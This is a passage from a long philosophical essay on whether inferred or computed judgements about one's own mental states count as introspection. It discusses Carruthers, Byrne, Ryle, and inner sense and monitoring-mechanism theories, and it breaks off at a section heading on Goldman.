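# Inferential and interpretive self-knowledge: when a computed judgement about one's own mind counts as introspection

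## What introspection is, and why inference seemed to exclude it

Introspection is, roughly, the way a person finds out about her own present state of mind without outside help. Someone on a long drive can usually say what she is thinking about, even after an hour of silence. To find out what her passenger is thinking about, she has to ask him or go by his face and what he said earlier. Philosophers have mostly accepted this contrast and held that we infer what goes on in other minds but not what goes on in our own. Several theories from the last few decades hold instead that a computation produces our beliefs about our own minds too. If they are right, it is hard to say when the result counts as introspection and when a person is merely applying to herself the method she uses on other people.

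A mental state is any condition or episode of a mind, such as believing that Paris is in France, wanting lunch, feeling an itch or seeing the moon. Propositional attitudes are states such as believing, judging, wanting and deciding, which have a content that a clause can express, such as "that it is raining". Sensory states are perceptions, mental images, bodily sensations and inner speech, the silent talking people do in their heads. The distinction matters because some theorists accept that we introspect our itches and images but deny that we introspect our beliefs. Mindreading is psychologists' word for attributing mental states to people, usually other people. Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, and it includes judgements such as "I am fairly sure of that answer" or "I will have forgotten this name by tomorrow".

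There is no agreed definition of introspection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) lists three conditions that nearly everyone imposes: the process must yield beliefs about a mind rather than the outside world, only about one's own mind, and only about what is happening now or has just happened. A woman who discovers that she is angry by seeing her face in a mirror has not introspected, because she could learn of anyone's anger that way. Many philosophers add that introspection must be direct, that it must detect a state that already existed, and that it takes a special effort of reflection, but all three additions are disputed. Directness is the hardest of these to reconcile with inference. Someone who sees a car twenty feet away, and infers from its presence that she is having a certain visual experience, has reached that belief too indirectly to satisfy the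 condition.

The philosopher Alex Byrne, in *Introspection and Evidence*, uses the word far more permissively, for whatever unaided means people have of knowing their present mental states. On his usage, a person who learned about herself exactly as she learns about others would still be introspecting. A broad sense that falls between the strict usage and Byrne's is better suited to comparing theories. In this sense, introspection is any reliable way of forming beliefs about one's own mental states that is not self-interpretive and that differs in kind from how we learn about other people's. A self-interpretive method works out one's state of mind from one's behaviour, one's situation and the rest of one's recent mental life. Because the broad definition does not require immediacy, it leaves open whether an inference could satisfy it.

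### Peculiar access and privileged access

Self-knowledge seems special in two ways, and philosophers often call both "privileged access". Byrne, in *Knowing What I Want*, uses an example to separate them. Jim, sitting in his office cubicle, knows that he wants a cup of tea without having to notice himself heading for the kettle. To learn whether his officemate Pam wants a coffee, he has to ask her or watch what she does. Jim has peculiar access to his own desire, meaning a way of learning about a mind that only its owner can use.

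A person has privileged access when her beliefs about her own mental states are more likely to amount to knowledge than her beliefs about someone else's. Suppose Jim thinks it is raining because Pam came in with a wet umbrella, although the rain stopped an hour ago. He is wrong about the weather, but he still knows that he believes it is raining. Suppose he also thinks that Pam believes it is raining, because he walked in wearing a wet raincoat. He could easily be mistaken about her belief, since she may not have noticed the coat, or may have noticed it and drawn no conclusion. The advantage is only comparative. As Byrne points out, a novice astronomer who takes the pole star for Venus is a poor judge of whether he is seeing a planet, but he is probably a worse judge of whether the colleague at the next telescope is seeing one, because her eyes may be shut.

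A person can have peculiar access to a mental state without having privileged access to it. A man can tell that he is anxious or depressed in a way that nobody else can use, yet his wife may be the better judge of it. Byrne remarks that, where moods are concerned, the old joke in which one behaviourist greets another with "You're fine! How am I?" is not much of a joke. His other example is knowing that one knows who directed *The Searchers*. One can know that John Ford directed the film only if he did, so it is harder to know that one knows this than to know that he directed it. Moods are the cleaner example, because the film case compares self-knowledge with knowledge of films and does not show that people judge their own knowledge any worse than they judge their neighbours'.

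A person can have privileged access to her own mind without peculiar access. Suppose someone concludes that she must like Thai food because she keeps driving across town to get it. She could apply the same method to her neighbour, but she is present for all of her own trips and sees few of the neighbour's, so she will more often be right about herself. Byrne makes the general point in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* that a person may need background information to know her own mind, and that this information may be easier to get in her own case.

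Peter Carruthers uses these terms differently in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive*. He calls self-knowledge "authoritative" where Byrne would call the access privileged, and "privileged" where Byrne would call it peculiar. Readers who miss this difference in terminology may wrongly think that the two disagree.

### The case for immediacy

In *The Concept of Mind*, Gilbert Ryle (1949) summarised the traditional picture in order to attack it. He called it the official doctrine and traced it chiefly to Descartes. On this doctrine, each person has two histories, a public one of the body and a private one of the mind. Each person knows directly at least some of their own mental episodes as they happen. Other people must infer that person's mental states from bodily movements, by analogy with their own conduct, and can never check the conclusion by observation.

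In its strongest form, the picture implies that a person cannot be wrong about her mental states and cannot be in one without knowing it. Few philosophers now defend either claim for all mental states. Pam, for example, cannot recall that her new officemate is called Andy until the name comes to her on the train home. As Byrne argues, she must have believed it all along, since otherwise nothing would explain her recalling it, but while the name escaped her she was in no position to know that she believed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) describes a woman named Kate who accepts her therapist's mistaken verdict that she distrusts her mother. Kate now has a false belief about her own attitude and does not realize that she trusts her mother.

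The idea that introspection is immediate outlasted the idea that it is infallible. Its clearest defenders say that we are acquainted with some of our mental states, and the encyclopedia distinguishes two kinds of directness in that claim. One concerns our evidence for the state, and the other concerns what lies between the state and our awareness of it. My knowledge that it rained last night is indirect in both ways, because I infer it from the wet pavement and a chain of events connects the rain to the pavement and then to my eyes. On the acquaintance view, awareness of a pain is direct in both ways, because I don't infer the pain from something else and nothing stands between it and my awareness of it.

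It follows that introspection is not inference, because inferring means relying on something else. The risk of error also supports this view. Any step in a chain of reasoning can go wrong (someone who infers rain from a wet pavement may be wrong, because a street-cleaning lorry could have wet it), so knowledge reached without any steps would be safer. Donald Davidson drew this conclusion in 1987, arguing that people usually know what they believe and want without using evidence, so their sincere statements about it avoid the failings of conclusions that rest on evidence.

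Byrne thinks it is a mistake to infer that a belief is likely to be accurate because it is immediate, and he gives a good counterexample. The names of winning horses seem to pop into a clairvoyant's head. He uses no evidence and draws no inference, yet he may be wrong about most races. Misleading evidence can't lead an immediate belief astray, but that doesn't show how often such beliefs are true. Philosophers who think self-knowledge is immediate therefore need a further reason to expect it to be accurate. For pain, they can appeal to the view, which many philosophers hold, that how a pain seems to the person who has it and how it really is are the same thing. They have no equally convincing reason for attitudes such as desires, since if Jim says he wants to run the company one day, his friends may sensibly wonder whether he does.

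### Ryle's alternative

Ryle wanted to show that introspection, conceived as a kind of inner perception, does not exist. To watch myself solving a problem, I would have to attend to the problem and to my solving it at the same time. Even if people can do that, Ryle argued, there is a limit to how many acts of attention anyone can perform at once, so some acts of introspection must go unintrospected. If we know about those in another way, we can ask whether we need introspection to know about our other mental acts. He also took from Hume the point that nobody can coolly inspect their own panic or fury, because anyone calm enough to inspect it is no longer panicking or furious.

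Ryle replaced inner perception with memory of what has just happened. On his account, I catch myself daydreaming shortly after the daydream has begun, much as I catch myself scratching. This memory gives me a record of what I did and felt, but I have to interpret it. I may remember yesterday's twinge vividly and still not know whether it was compassion or guilt.

For the larger questions, Ryle described how a teacher gets to know a pupil. The teacher sees how the pupil works, hears how he talks and what excuses he makes, and measures him against his classmates. In this way the teacher finds out that the pupil is witty and ambitious but also lazy. Ryle wrote that it makes no important difference if I happen to be that pupil. I have more evidence, because I am always present when I make my excuses and I also hear my own "unspoken soliloquies", but it is hard to be neutral when I am both examiner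 and candidate. These are differences of degree, and not all of them favour self-knowledge, but in principle John Doe finds out about John Doe in the same ways he finds out about Richard Roe.

The pupil example may be too favourable to Ryle, because laziness and wit are character traits, and philosophers today generally agree that we do not introspect those. Ryle's claim is much bolder about the driver's passing thoughts, and here his critics have caricatured him as believing that people must watch their own behaviour to learn what is on their minds. Byrne defends him in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. I can learn what you are thinking by hearing you talk, and on Ryle's view my silent talk is evidence of my own thoughts for basically the same reason.

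This answers the caricature, but Ryle did not explain how I come to know about my inner speech, which only I can hear. He also acknowledged twinges and tickles that no onlooker could detect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that complete parity between knowing oneself and knowing others is probably impossible to sustain, and it is hard to see how Ryle could have resisted that conclusion. His case for parity is strong for motives and traits, unsettled for thoughts and weak for sensations.

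### The assumption both sides share

Traditional philosophers reasoned that self-knowledge is special, so we cannot get it by inference. Ryle held that we learn about ourselves largely by generalising from what we do and say, so self-knowledge is not special, or is special only in degree. Both arguments rely on the premise that if people infer their own mental states, their knowledge of those states is not special.

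In 1989, Paul Boghossian posed a well-known puzzle about how we know our own attitudes, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in its entry on self-knowledge. We could know them by inner observation, by inference, or on the basis of nothing, but none of these seems to work. Observation looks unpromising because attitudes consist partly in relations to other things. Wanting lemonade, for example, partly consists in being disposed to go to the refrigerator if one thinks there is some in it, and inner observation seems unable to detect a fact of that sort. Boghossian argued that inference and "nothing" would not give us truly privileged access.

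The conditional was attractive because philosophers thought of inferring a mental state as reasoning from conduct, which anyone who has the evidence can do. Inference also seemed to need a starting point. If the driver infers her thoughts from her inner speech, she needs to know about the inner speech, and if she infers that too, she needs to know something further. Eventually, it seems, she must know something about her own mind without inferring it. But this argument shows at most that some self-knowledge is immediate. The rest, including all our knowledge of our own beliefs and desires, could still be inferred.

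The conditional looks much less secure once we distinguish peculiar from privileged access. The diner who infers her taste for Thai food from her own driving is better placed to know her own tastes than those of anyone she might observe, so inference can give privileged access. It might even give peculiar access, if some pattern of inference works only in one's own case. Byrne believes he has found one in the step from "it is raining" to "I believe that it is raining", which is a good way for Jim to learn what he believes but would be a very unreliable way to learn what Pam believes.

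The driver may be inferring her own thoughts even if she has no sense of reasoning her way to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik compares us to chess experts, who seem simply to see that a move is strong because their theorising is so practised that they no longer notice it. If she is right that we are similarly expert about minds, an inference about oneself could feel exactly like immediate knowledge.

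The answer also depends on how self-knowledge and mindreading are related. *How we know our own minds* (Carruthers, 2009) compares four possibilities. The first is that we have two mechanisms, one for understanding other people and one for monitoring our own states. The second is that a single mechanism works out other people's states from what they do but receives information about our own by a private route. The third is that self-knowledge comes first, and we understand others by recognising states in ourselves and attributing similar ones to them. The fourth is that mindreading comes first, and we know our own attitudes by turning our capacity for understanding others on ourselves.

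Carruthers defends the mindreading-first model. He says the other three models allow for introspection of propositional attitudes and his does not, though he accepts introspection of perceptions and images. The models don't differ over whether computation is involved, since a mechanism that monitors its owner's beliefs also has to process information. Vision processes information too, and nobody describes it as interpreting a person. Carruthers therefore excludes from introspection only a particular sort of process, one that draws on the person's own behaviour, circumstances and recent mental life, rather than inference as such. This leaves open which kinds of inference, if any, are compatible with introspection.

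## The difference between inferring and interpreting

Carruthers distinguished inferring from interpreting in *How we know our own minds* (2009) by the information a process uses. The article also gives the broad definition of introspection, which requires a reliable method that is neither self-interpretive nor the same in kind as the way we learn about other minds. An organ that scans the brain would satisfy the last two conditions, and so might a rule of reasoning that works only in the first person, or a form of awareness that involves no steps. Because the definition covers so many methods, Carruthers makes a bolder claim when he denies that people have any such access to their attitudes.

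Carruthers adds that a process can be inferential without being self-interpretive. An inferential process computes its output from input data, often with the help of general assumptions that can be false in a given case. An interpretive process draws on the person's current circumstances, her current or recent behaviour, and "any other information about the subject's current or recent mental life". All of this can be called collateral information. Carruthers singles it out because it is the evidence we use to work out what is on other people's minds. If someone sees a colleague glance at the clock and gather up his papers, and remembers him mentioning a train, she can work out that he wants to leave. If she arrives at "I want to leave" by noticing the same sort of thing about herself, she is interpreting herself.

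A person interpreting her own mind need not notice that she is doing so, just as Gopnik's chess experts don't notice their theorising, and Carruthers's opponents can accept this. Georges Rey has suggested that attitudes carry tags identifying them as judgements, desires and so on, which the mind can read without any interpretation. In a reply to Rey posted by the National Humanities Center (2011), Carruthers points out that even on this account, some seemingly introspective knowledge comes from tags and some from turning mindreading on oneself, and the two kinds of case may seem exactly alike. He concludes that a theory with only the second mechanism is preferable, all else being equal, because it is simpler. He and Rey dispute whether all else is equal, but they agree that a person can't settle this by consulting her own impressions.

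### What vision takes for granted

Carruthers uses vision as his model of inference without interpretation. In *Unconscious Inference*, Cavanagh (2025) describes the visual system as making rapid, unconscious choices that organise the input from the eyes into a scene with objects, depth, light and action. It has to make choices because different scenes can produce the same image. Carruthers mentions two assumptions that help, namely that light comes from above and that moving objects are locally rigid.

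A round patch on a grey wall is brighter at the top than at the bottom. It could be a bump lit from above, since the upper half of a bump faces the light. It could also be a dent lit from below, because the upper part of the hollow faces downwards. You can't tell which it is from the image alone.

Now suppose that bumps and dents are equally common, that light comes from above 90 per cent of the time, and that the shape of a patch has no bearing on where the light is. Of 100 bumps, 90 will be brighter at the top. Of 100 dents, only 10 will be. So 90 of the 100 patches with a bright top are bumps, and the probability that this patch is a bump is

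(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

The probability that the patch is a bump matches the probability that the light comes from above only because bumps and dents are equally common. On a car roof after a hailstorm, where perhaps nine patches in ten are dents, a patch with a bright top would be equally likely to be a bump or a dent. A visual system that goes straight from "bright at the top" to "bump" therefore relies on assumptions about both shapes and light.

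Both assumptions are about what is generally true, so they mislead in unusual cases. In a room lit only by a lamp on the floor, every bump looks like a dent and every dent like a bump, even if the assumption that light comes from above is right nine times in ten overall. Turning a photograph of a crater upside down can also make the crater look like a dome, often even to someone who knows about the trick.

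The rigidity assumption works in a similar way. If a bent piece of wire rotates behind a screen and casts its shadow on it, the moving outline could come from a flat figure that keeps changing shape or from a solid one that keeps its shape and turns. People tend to see the solid one. They would be wrong if somebody had drawn a flat figure and animated it to stretch in just the right way. (The assumption has to be local because many moving things, such as hands and flags, bend as a whole while neighbouring points stay roughly the same distance apart.)

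The visual system doesn't need information about the particular object's history in either case. A decorator who remembers hitting the wall with a ladder last week, and concludes that the patch must be a dent, is using collateral information about the patch. Byrne makes the same comparison in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, remarking that one can see that a thing is red, moving or dimpled without relying on what has recently happened to it or on whether it is a strawberry.

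Psychologists have disagreed about how much people's knowledge and expectations shape what they see since the nineteenth century, when Hermann von Helmholtz proposed unconscious inference. Carruthers's comparison doesn't depend on who is right, because it needs only some visual processes that reach a conclusion from an image and a few general assumptions. The shading example is a good candidate. But a patch on a wall has no mental life to interpret, so although vision shows that fallible inference doesn't have to consult the particulars of the case, it gives no reason to think that anything in the head infers our desires in this way.

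### Two ways to monitor a desire

Suppose that whenever Jim wants a cup of tea, the desire itself causes a certain signal in his brain. A first monitor receives only this signal and applies a fixed rule that makes Jim believe he wants tea whenever the signal is strong enough. The signal is also strong when he vividly imagines drinking tea without wanting any. Out of every 1,000 strong signals, 900 come from a desire and 100 from imagination.

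This monitor is inferential in the same way as vision, because it goes from a signal to a conclusion that the signal doesn't guarantee. Jim is right nine times in ten because strong signals generally come from desires. But the monitor doesn't interpret him, since it has no information about where he is or what he has been doing. It is a minimal version of what philosophers call inner sense. Roche, in *A Difficulty for Testing the Inner Sense Theory of Introspection*, describes inner sense as a special, quasi-perceptual method of detecting one's own mental states, and names David Armstrong and William Lycan among its recent defenders.

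A second monitor receives the same signal and also uses information about what Jim has just done and where he is. Suppose a strong signal arrives just after he has finished his second mug and pushed it away. He does this on 18 of the 900 occasions when he wants more tea, and on 40 of the 100 when he is only imagining it. The probability that he wants tea is then 18/58, or about 0.31, so the second monitor doesn't attribute the desire to him. If the signal instead arrives while he is walking towards the kettle, which he does on 180 of the 900 occasions and on 5 of the 100, the probability is 180/185, or about 0.97.

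The second monitor is better. It catches mistakes that the first is bound to make, and if it weighs its evidence properly, the extra information can only help on average. But on Carruthers's definition, the first monitor introspects and the second interprets, because he sorts processes by the information they use. An interpretive process may therefore be more accurate than an introspective one because it uses more information, which will seem perverse to anyone who thinks of introspection as the best way of knowing one's own mind.

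The monitors also make different kinds of mistake. If a colleague sends Jim to the kitchen for milk and he forgets the errand on the way, the second monitor may treat his walk as a sign that he wants tea. Pam could make the same mistake if she were watching him. The first monitor wouldn't make that mistake, but it could wrongly register a desire for tea if a colleague described a good cup so well that Jim could almost taste it. Pam might see that he has no interest in getting up. We can therefore investigate which kind of monitor people have by looking at what changes their beliefs about themselves. If planting misleading evidence about Jim's behaviour changes what he thinks he wants, some part of the process uses his behaviour.

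Taken literally, the definition makes a process interpretive if it uses any collateral information. The second monitor would therefore count as interpretive even if it relied almost entirely on the signal and used information about Jim's surroundings only to break ties.

### How the two conditions come apart

A process could be non-interpretive without differing in kind from how we learn about other minds, or the reverse. The two conditions can look like one because interpretation uses collateral information, which is the sort of information we use to learn about other people's minds.

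Suppose engineers give Jim a receiver that picks up the corresponding signal in Pam's brain, and he learns that she wants coffee by applying the same fixed rule to her signal as to his own. He isn't interpreting either of them. But he now knows his own desire in the same way that he knows hers, so on a strict reading he is no longer introspecting. This is odd, because the way he detects his own desire hasn't changed. The more sensible reading compares his method with how people ordinarily learn about others, which doesn't involve receivers, so he still counts as introspecting.

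Suppose instead that Jim's brain contains a mechanism that works out only his own intentions, by combining the commands on their way to his muscles with information about which room he is in. No onlooker has access to those commands, and Jim can't use the mechanism to understand other people, so it plausibly differs in kind from the way he learns about Pam's intentions. But it relies on what he is doing and where he is, so it is interpretive, and the knowledge it gives him isn't introspection in Carruthers's sense.

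A defender of the second condition has to decide what makes two methods different in kind, and the choice matters for inner speech. Carruthers holds that when people "hear" their own silent sentences, they understand them with the mechanisms they use to understand other people's speech, perhaps slightly adjusted. On this view, learning one's thoughts from inner speech involves the same kind of procedure as learning a friend's thoughts from her conversation. The evidence is still different, because nobody else can hear the silent sentences. Byrne has this evidence in mind when he says that Carruthers slightly exaggerates in holding that our access to our own thoughts is no different in principle from our access to other people's. The answer is firmer under the first condition, because the silent sentences are part of the person's recent mental life whether or not anyone else could hear them,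 and she is using them to work out something further about her mind.

The mechanism that carries out a process also doesn't determine whether the process is interpretive. When someone sees a friend smile, her mindreading capacity needs a visual representation of the smile to interpret what the friend feels. Carruthers argues that if this capacity includes the concept of seeing, it could use the same representation to judge that she is seeing a person smile. It could do this without interpreting her, because it needs only the representation it already has and no information about her own behaviour or situation. So Carruthers can hold that mindreading gives people non-interpretive access to what they see.

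### Other states as evidence

The hardest part of the definition is the clause about "any other information" concerning the person's current or recent mental life, but the definition needs it. If Pam believes that it is raining and wants to stay dry, Jim can infer that she intends to take an umbrella. He might infer his own intention from his own belief and desire in the same way. Without the clause, this second inference would not count as interpretation because it uses no facts about behaviour, even though people routinely use the same reasoning to make sense of each other.

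But the clause can't cover all information about a person's mental life, or nobody could introspect anything. A process that detects Jim's desire for tea has to use information about that desire. The word "other" therefore limits the clause to information about states besides the one being reported. A process interprets when it treats one state as evidence for another, but not when it responds to a signal from the state it reports.

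Applying this test requires knowing where one state stops and the next begins, which is often unclear. Suppose a woman waiting for medical results notices a tightness in her chest and realises that she is afraid. If the tightness is part of the fear, she has picked up a signal from the fear itself, but if it is an effect of the fear, she has used a bodily sensation as evidence for an emotion and so is interpreting. Her thinking may be the same either way, and which description is right depends on what fear is. Or suppose she silently says to herself, "I'll phone her tonight". Those who think this sentence is the decision can say that she introspects her decision by hearing it, while those who think it merely expresses a decision taken elsewhere will say that she is interpreting. Carruthers's definition doesn't specify which view of fear or of decisions is right, so it isn't enough to determine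 whether she is introspecting in either case.

The clause also concerns information *about* mental states, not the information those states carry. Byrne draws this distinction while discussing what it means for a process to have "access" to a belief. The process could have access to the fact that Jim believes it is raining, or to what he believes, namely that it is raining. Practically all reasoning uses what the reasoner believes. If that made a process interpretive, working out that the washing on the line will be wet would count as interpreting oneself. Carruthers's definition is therefore plausible only if it concerns the first kind of access.

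### Generalisations about oneself

People also learn things about themselves over the years. This knowledge differs both from general facts about the world, such as the direction light comes from, and from information about what they have just done. Suppose Jim has learned that when he snaps at Pam late in the morning, he is usually hungry. If he snaps at her late this morning and concludes that he is hungry, he is interpreting himself, because he is applying a rule he learned over years to something he just did.

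Suppose instead that Jim's brain has learned over the same years that a certain faint signal generally comes from hunger and rarely from nerves, and the signal now leads him to believe that he is hungry. This rule may be accurate because of a long record of what Jim ate and how he felt afterwards, but when he applies it, the only information he uses is the signal. The rule works like the assumption about light, which would be just as general if each person had learned it in childhood from ceiling lamps and the sun. Whether a process is interpretive therefore depends on the information it uses at the time, and a process can use a rule non-interpretively even if the rule came from self-interpretation.

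Some generalisations can be applied without any information from the occasion. A father who has wanted his children to be happy for as long as they have been alive may conclude that he wants it now. He consults nothing current or recent, so by the letter of the definition he isn't interpreting himself. Nobody would want to call this introspection, though, and the second condition excludes it because his method doesn't differ in kind from that of his neighbours, who have known him for years and can reach the same conclusion in exactly the same way.

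The definition leaves some cases open because "recent" has no sharp limit. If Jim gives up tea but goes on imagining it, most strong signals will soon come from imagination, and a monitor with a fixed rule will keep producing the judgement that he wants tea. A monitor that adjusted its rule after every few mistakes would become accurate again, but the adjusted rule would contain information about the past few days of his mental life. Whether that rule counts as a general assumption or as collateral information depends on how far back "recent" goes.

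### Access and accuracy

Byrne restates the distinction in terms of what a person can know. He uses "background knowledge" for everything on Carruthers's list, such as knowledge of the person's circumstances and behaviour. A person has non-interpretive access to a kind of mental state if they can know that they are in a state of that kind without relying on background knowledge, and interpretive access if they can know this only by relying on it. Byrne offers this as a loose characterisation, partly to replace the word "transparent", which Carruthers uses for non-interpretive access in his book *The Opacity of Mind* but most philosophers use for something else.

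The restatement makes explicit that the answer may vary with the kind of mental state. A person could have non-interpretive access to her itches but only interpretive access to her decisions. The restatement also changes the question slightly, because Carruthers's definition applies to a process, whereas Byrne's applies to a capacity, which a person may seldom use. If Jim could tell that he was hungry from the signal alone but nearly always went by the clock, most of his beliefs about his hunger would come from interpretation, but he would still have non-interpretive access to it.

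Byrne then asks whether non-interpretive access is connected to privileged access, the comparative advantage that people may have in judging their own minds. He answers that, with one exception, the two are independent. A capacity to know one's mind without background knowledge might be so hard to exercise that most of the resulting beliefs were false. Similarly, seeing that something is dimpled requires no collateral information, but people could still often be wrong about what is dimpled. Access can also be privileged but interpretive, as when the diner infers from her trips across town that she likes Thai food.

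The diner's case is one of four possible combinations. Jim's first monitor gives him non-interpretive access to his desire for tea. He has no comparable way of detecting Pam's desires, so his access may well be privileged too.

A person can have non-interpretive access without privilege. Suppose Jim also has a monitor for envy that often responds to tiredness. When it leads him to believe that he is envious, he is right three times in ten, mostly when he is well rested, whereas he is right seven times in ten when he judges from Pam's face at promotion announcements that she is envious. He still has the capacity to know of his own envy without background knowledge, because the monitor sometimes gives him that knowledge. But he hardly has introspection in Carruthers's sense, which requires a reliable method. Byrne's non-interpretive access therefore requires less than Carruthers's introspection.

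Access to one's own mind can be both interpretive and unprivileged. Suppose a man concludes that he has forgiven his brother because he still sends him a birthday card every year. He overlooks the curt message in the card, though he would notice it in anyone else's. He is a good judge of whether his friends have forgiven their relatives. He has far more evidence about himself than about them, but he reads the evidence about himself too kindly. Carruthers allows for such cases. He accepts that we often have more evidence about ourselves than about others, but denies that more evidence always makes conclusions more reliable.

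If Byrne is right, people's mistakes about their own minds can't show that they interpret themselves, because a poor monitor makes mistakes too. A good record can't show that they introspect either, because the second monitor had a better record than the first.

Byrne's exception is infallible self-knowledge, where anyone who believes she is in a mental state of a certain kind knows that she is. Her access to states of that kind can't be merely interpretive, because interpretation relies on background assumptions. Some of these will presumably fall short of knowledge, and so will any belief that rests on them. The argument seems to apply equally to inference without interpretation, since general assumptions can also be false, as the one about light is in a room with a lamp on the floor. Anyone who starts from infallible self-knowledge will therefore reject both inference and interpretation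 without needing to distinguish them, but those who allow that people can be wrong about their own minds need a separate argument against each.

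## Accounts on which the mind computes its own states without interpreting them

Jim's first monitor, which applied a fixed rule to a single signal, was a simplified example. Several philosophers believe people have a real monitor of roughly this kind and have tried to explain how it works. Others think people don't need a monitor to know what they believe, because they can find out by thinking about the world.

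### Inner sense

John Locke held that we perceive the operations of our own minds through something so like a sense that it could be called one. In 1968 David Armstrong turned this idea into a hypothesis about the brain. He described introspection as a "self-scanning process in the brain" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), which he took to be quick, simple, nearly continuous and largely free of influence from other mental processes. The input is a mental state, such as a pain, and the output is an awareness of that state. Armstrong insisted that the two are distinct, so the scanner could miss a pain or register one that the person doesn't have.

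William Lycan's version is similar, but his scanner is a mechanism of attention that a person directs at her own mental states. Lycan also uses inner sense to explain some aspects of consciousness. Someone could reject that explanation and still think people learn about their own minds this way.

Inner sense theories liken introspection to perception only loosely. Roche's dissertation, *Self-Knowledge* (2013), sets out the features of ordinary perception that Sydney Shoemaker, a leading critic of inner sense, listed in 1994. Two of them are essential to the theory. When I see a tree, the tree causes my belief that it is there by a mechanism that normally produces true beliefs, and the tree would be there whether or not I saw it. Inner sense theorists say the same about my intention to go to the shop and my belief that I have it. Shoemaker calls any theory with both features a "broad perceptual"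 model. Its defenders don't claim that we have an inner eye to point at our intentions, or that feeling a pain in the knee involves a further sensation of the pain. Armstrong observed that we also sense the position of our limbs without an organ that we point, and we still count that as perception.

Armstrong and Lycan both hold that inner sense is private because our scanners happen to be connected only to our own brains. Armstrong thought it conceivable that someone could be directly aware of another person's mental states, and suggested that this is what believers in telepathy accept. Someone with this awareness would be like Jim with his receiver. But people don't ordinarily learn about each other by scanning, and a scanner doesn't use collateral information, so a reliable one would meet both of Carruthers's conditions.

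This does not explain how a scanner could distinguish a belief from a wish. It might identify a pain by how the pain feels, but it is far from obvious that believing that Paris is in France feels like anything.

### The monitoring mechanism

Nichols and Stich, in *Reading One's Own Mind*, propose a simple mechanism for detecting one's own mental states. They first distinguish detecting mental states from reasoning about them. When we work out that someone wants ice cream and thinks the corner shop sells it, we are detecting her mental states, and when we predict from this that she will go there, we are reasoning about them. They accept that we reason about ourselves and others with the same body of psychological knowledge, but deny that we use it to detect our own states.

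Nichols and Stich argue against the theory theory, on which people apply a theory of how minds work to themselves as well as to others. They object that if people have only observed behaviour and memory to apply the theory to, it can't explain how they can report their thoughts while sitting still. In one experiment, people judged whether two letters, such as R and P, were in alphabetical order, and then said that they had run through a stretch of the alphabet in their heads. Their reaction times correlated with the number of letters they reported, so the reports were probably accurate. Gopnik suggested that people may also detect a vague inner signal, a "Cartesian buzz". Nichols and Stich reply that nobody has explained how someone could learn from a buzz that she wants to spend Christmas in Paris. They add that if she already has information about her own beliefs and desires, she doesn't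 need a theory to work out what they are.

This is a good argument against the theory theory as its defenders had stated it, but it overlooks an intermediate kind of evidence. A person who silently runs through the alphabet can hear herself doing it. Such inner speech is much more informative than a buzz, though it is not itself a belief or a desire. Carruthers relies on this kind of evidence.

The mechanism that Nichols and Stich propose in place of the theory assumes that believing something means having a mental representation with that content in the "Belief Box", and that wanting something means having one in the "Desire Box". It also assumes that the boxes stand for causal roles rather than places in the brain, so a representation is in the Belief Box if it has the causes and effects characteristic of beliefs.

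Suppose Jim believes that it is raining. When something activates the monitoring mechanism, it copies the representation "it is raining" from his Belief Box, inserts the copy into the schema "I believe that ___", and puts the result back in the Belief Box. He now believes that he believes it is raining. If he wants to drink tea, the mechanism copies the representation of drinking tea from the Desire Box and uses the schema "I desire that ___", but it still puts the result in the Belief Box, because Jim gains a belief about his desire. For perceptions, which may not consist of representations that can be copied, Nichols and Stich tentatively suggest a separate and more complicated set of monitors, and admit that they can't say much about how these work.

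People can have an unlimited number of beliefs, so a mechanism that had to recognise each of them would need an unlimited number of categories. A mechanism that copies beliefs avoids this problem because it doesn't need to recognise what a belief is about, any more than a photocopier needs to recognise what is on the page.

But copying can't settle what type of attitude the representation belongs to. "It is raining" is the same representation whether Jim believes it, hopes it or merely supposes it for the sake of argument. As Roche points out, the suggestion that the mechanism only has to detect which box the representation came from takes the metaphor literally. Saying that a representation is in the Belief Box means that it would make Jim pick up his umbrella if he wanted to stay dry and were about to go out. Alvin Goldman objected in 2006 that a simple mechanism couldn't detect what a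 state would do in various circumstances. It also couldn't detect how strongly Jim believes or wants something.

A separate monitor for each type of attitude would not solve the problem, because something would still have to connect the belief monitor to all of Jim's beliefs, including the ones he acquired this morning, without connecting it to his hopes. Roche concludes that inner sense theories are committed to the claim that the neural states that realise beliefs differ detectably from those that realise desires. This could turn out to be true, but our everyday understanding of belief doesn't guarantee it.

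If there is such a difference, the monitoring mechanism meets both conditions. It uses only the state it reports, and nobody can use it to copy anyone else's beliefs. It is less like perception than Armstrong's scanner is, because it doesn't identify beliefs by how they feel (Nichols 2000, *The Mind's "I" and the Theory of Mind's "I"*). Nichols compares it to the part of vision that keeps making two lines look unequal after a person has measured them and found them equal. Both do one job quickly and with very little outside information.

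The monitoring mechanism can err by using the wrong schema or by failing to operate. Nichols and Stich also allow that people can have false beliefs about their attitudes when it works perfectly, because the ordinary capacity for mindreading sometimes produces its own judgement. If mindreading produces the judgement that Jim believes the shop is open and the monitor doesn't, they leave the question of which result prevails to future research. The theory is therefore hard to refute with examples of mistaken self-knowledge, since its defenders can attribute any particular mistake to mindreading. Testing it requires knowing when each system is at work.

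Children might provide such a test, because Nichols and Stich think the monitor is innate and starts working long before children can understand other minds. Nichols cites an experiment by Betty Repacholi and Alison Gopnik in which an adult tasted crackers with disgust and broccoli with pleasure, or the other way round. Whatever the adult's expression, fourteen-month-olds shared the crackers, which they preferred. Eighteen-month-olds took the expression into account. According to Nichols, the younger children detected their own preference and attributed it to the adult. But they may just have thought crackers were the nice food and handed them over, with no belief about what anyone wanted.

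The evidence against an early monitor is weak too. Peters (2018), in *Introspection, mindreading, and the transparency of belief*, cites Wellman, Cross and Watson's meta-analysis of 178 studies, which found that young children are as bad at attributing false beliefs to themselves as to others, and improve at the same age. Peters takes this as evidence against such a monitor. However, children in these experiments have to say what they thought before they discovered their mistake. They no longer hold the false belief, so a mechanism that copies current beliefs could not supply it.

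### Goldman's code

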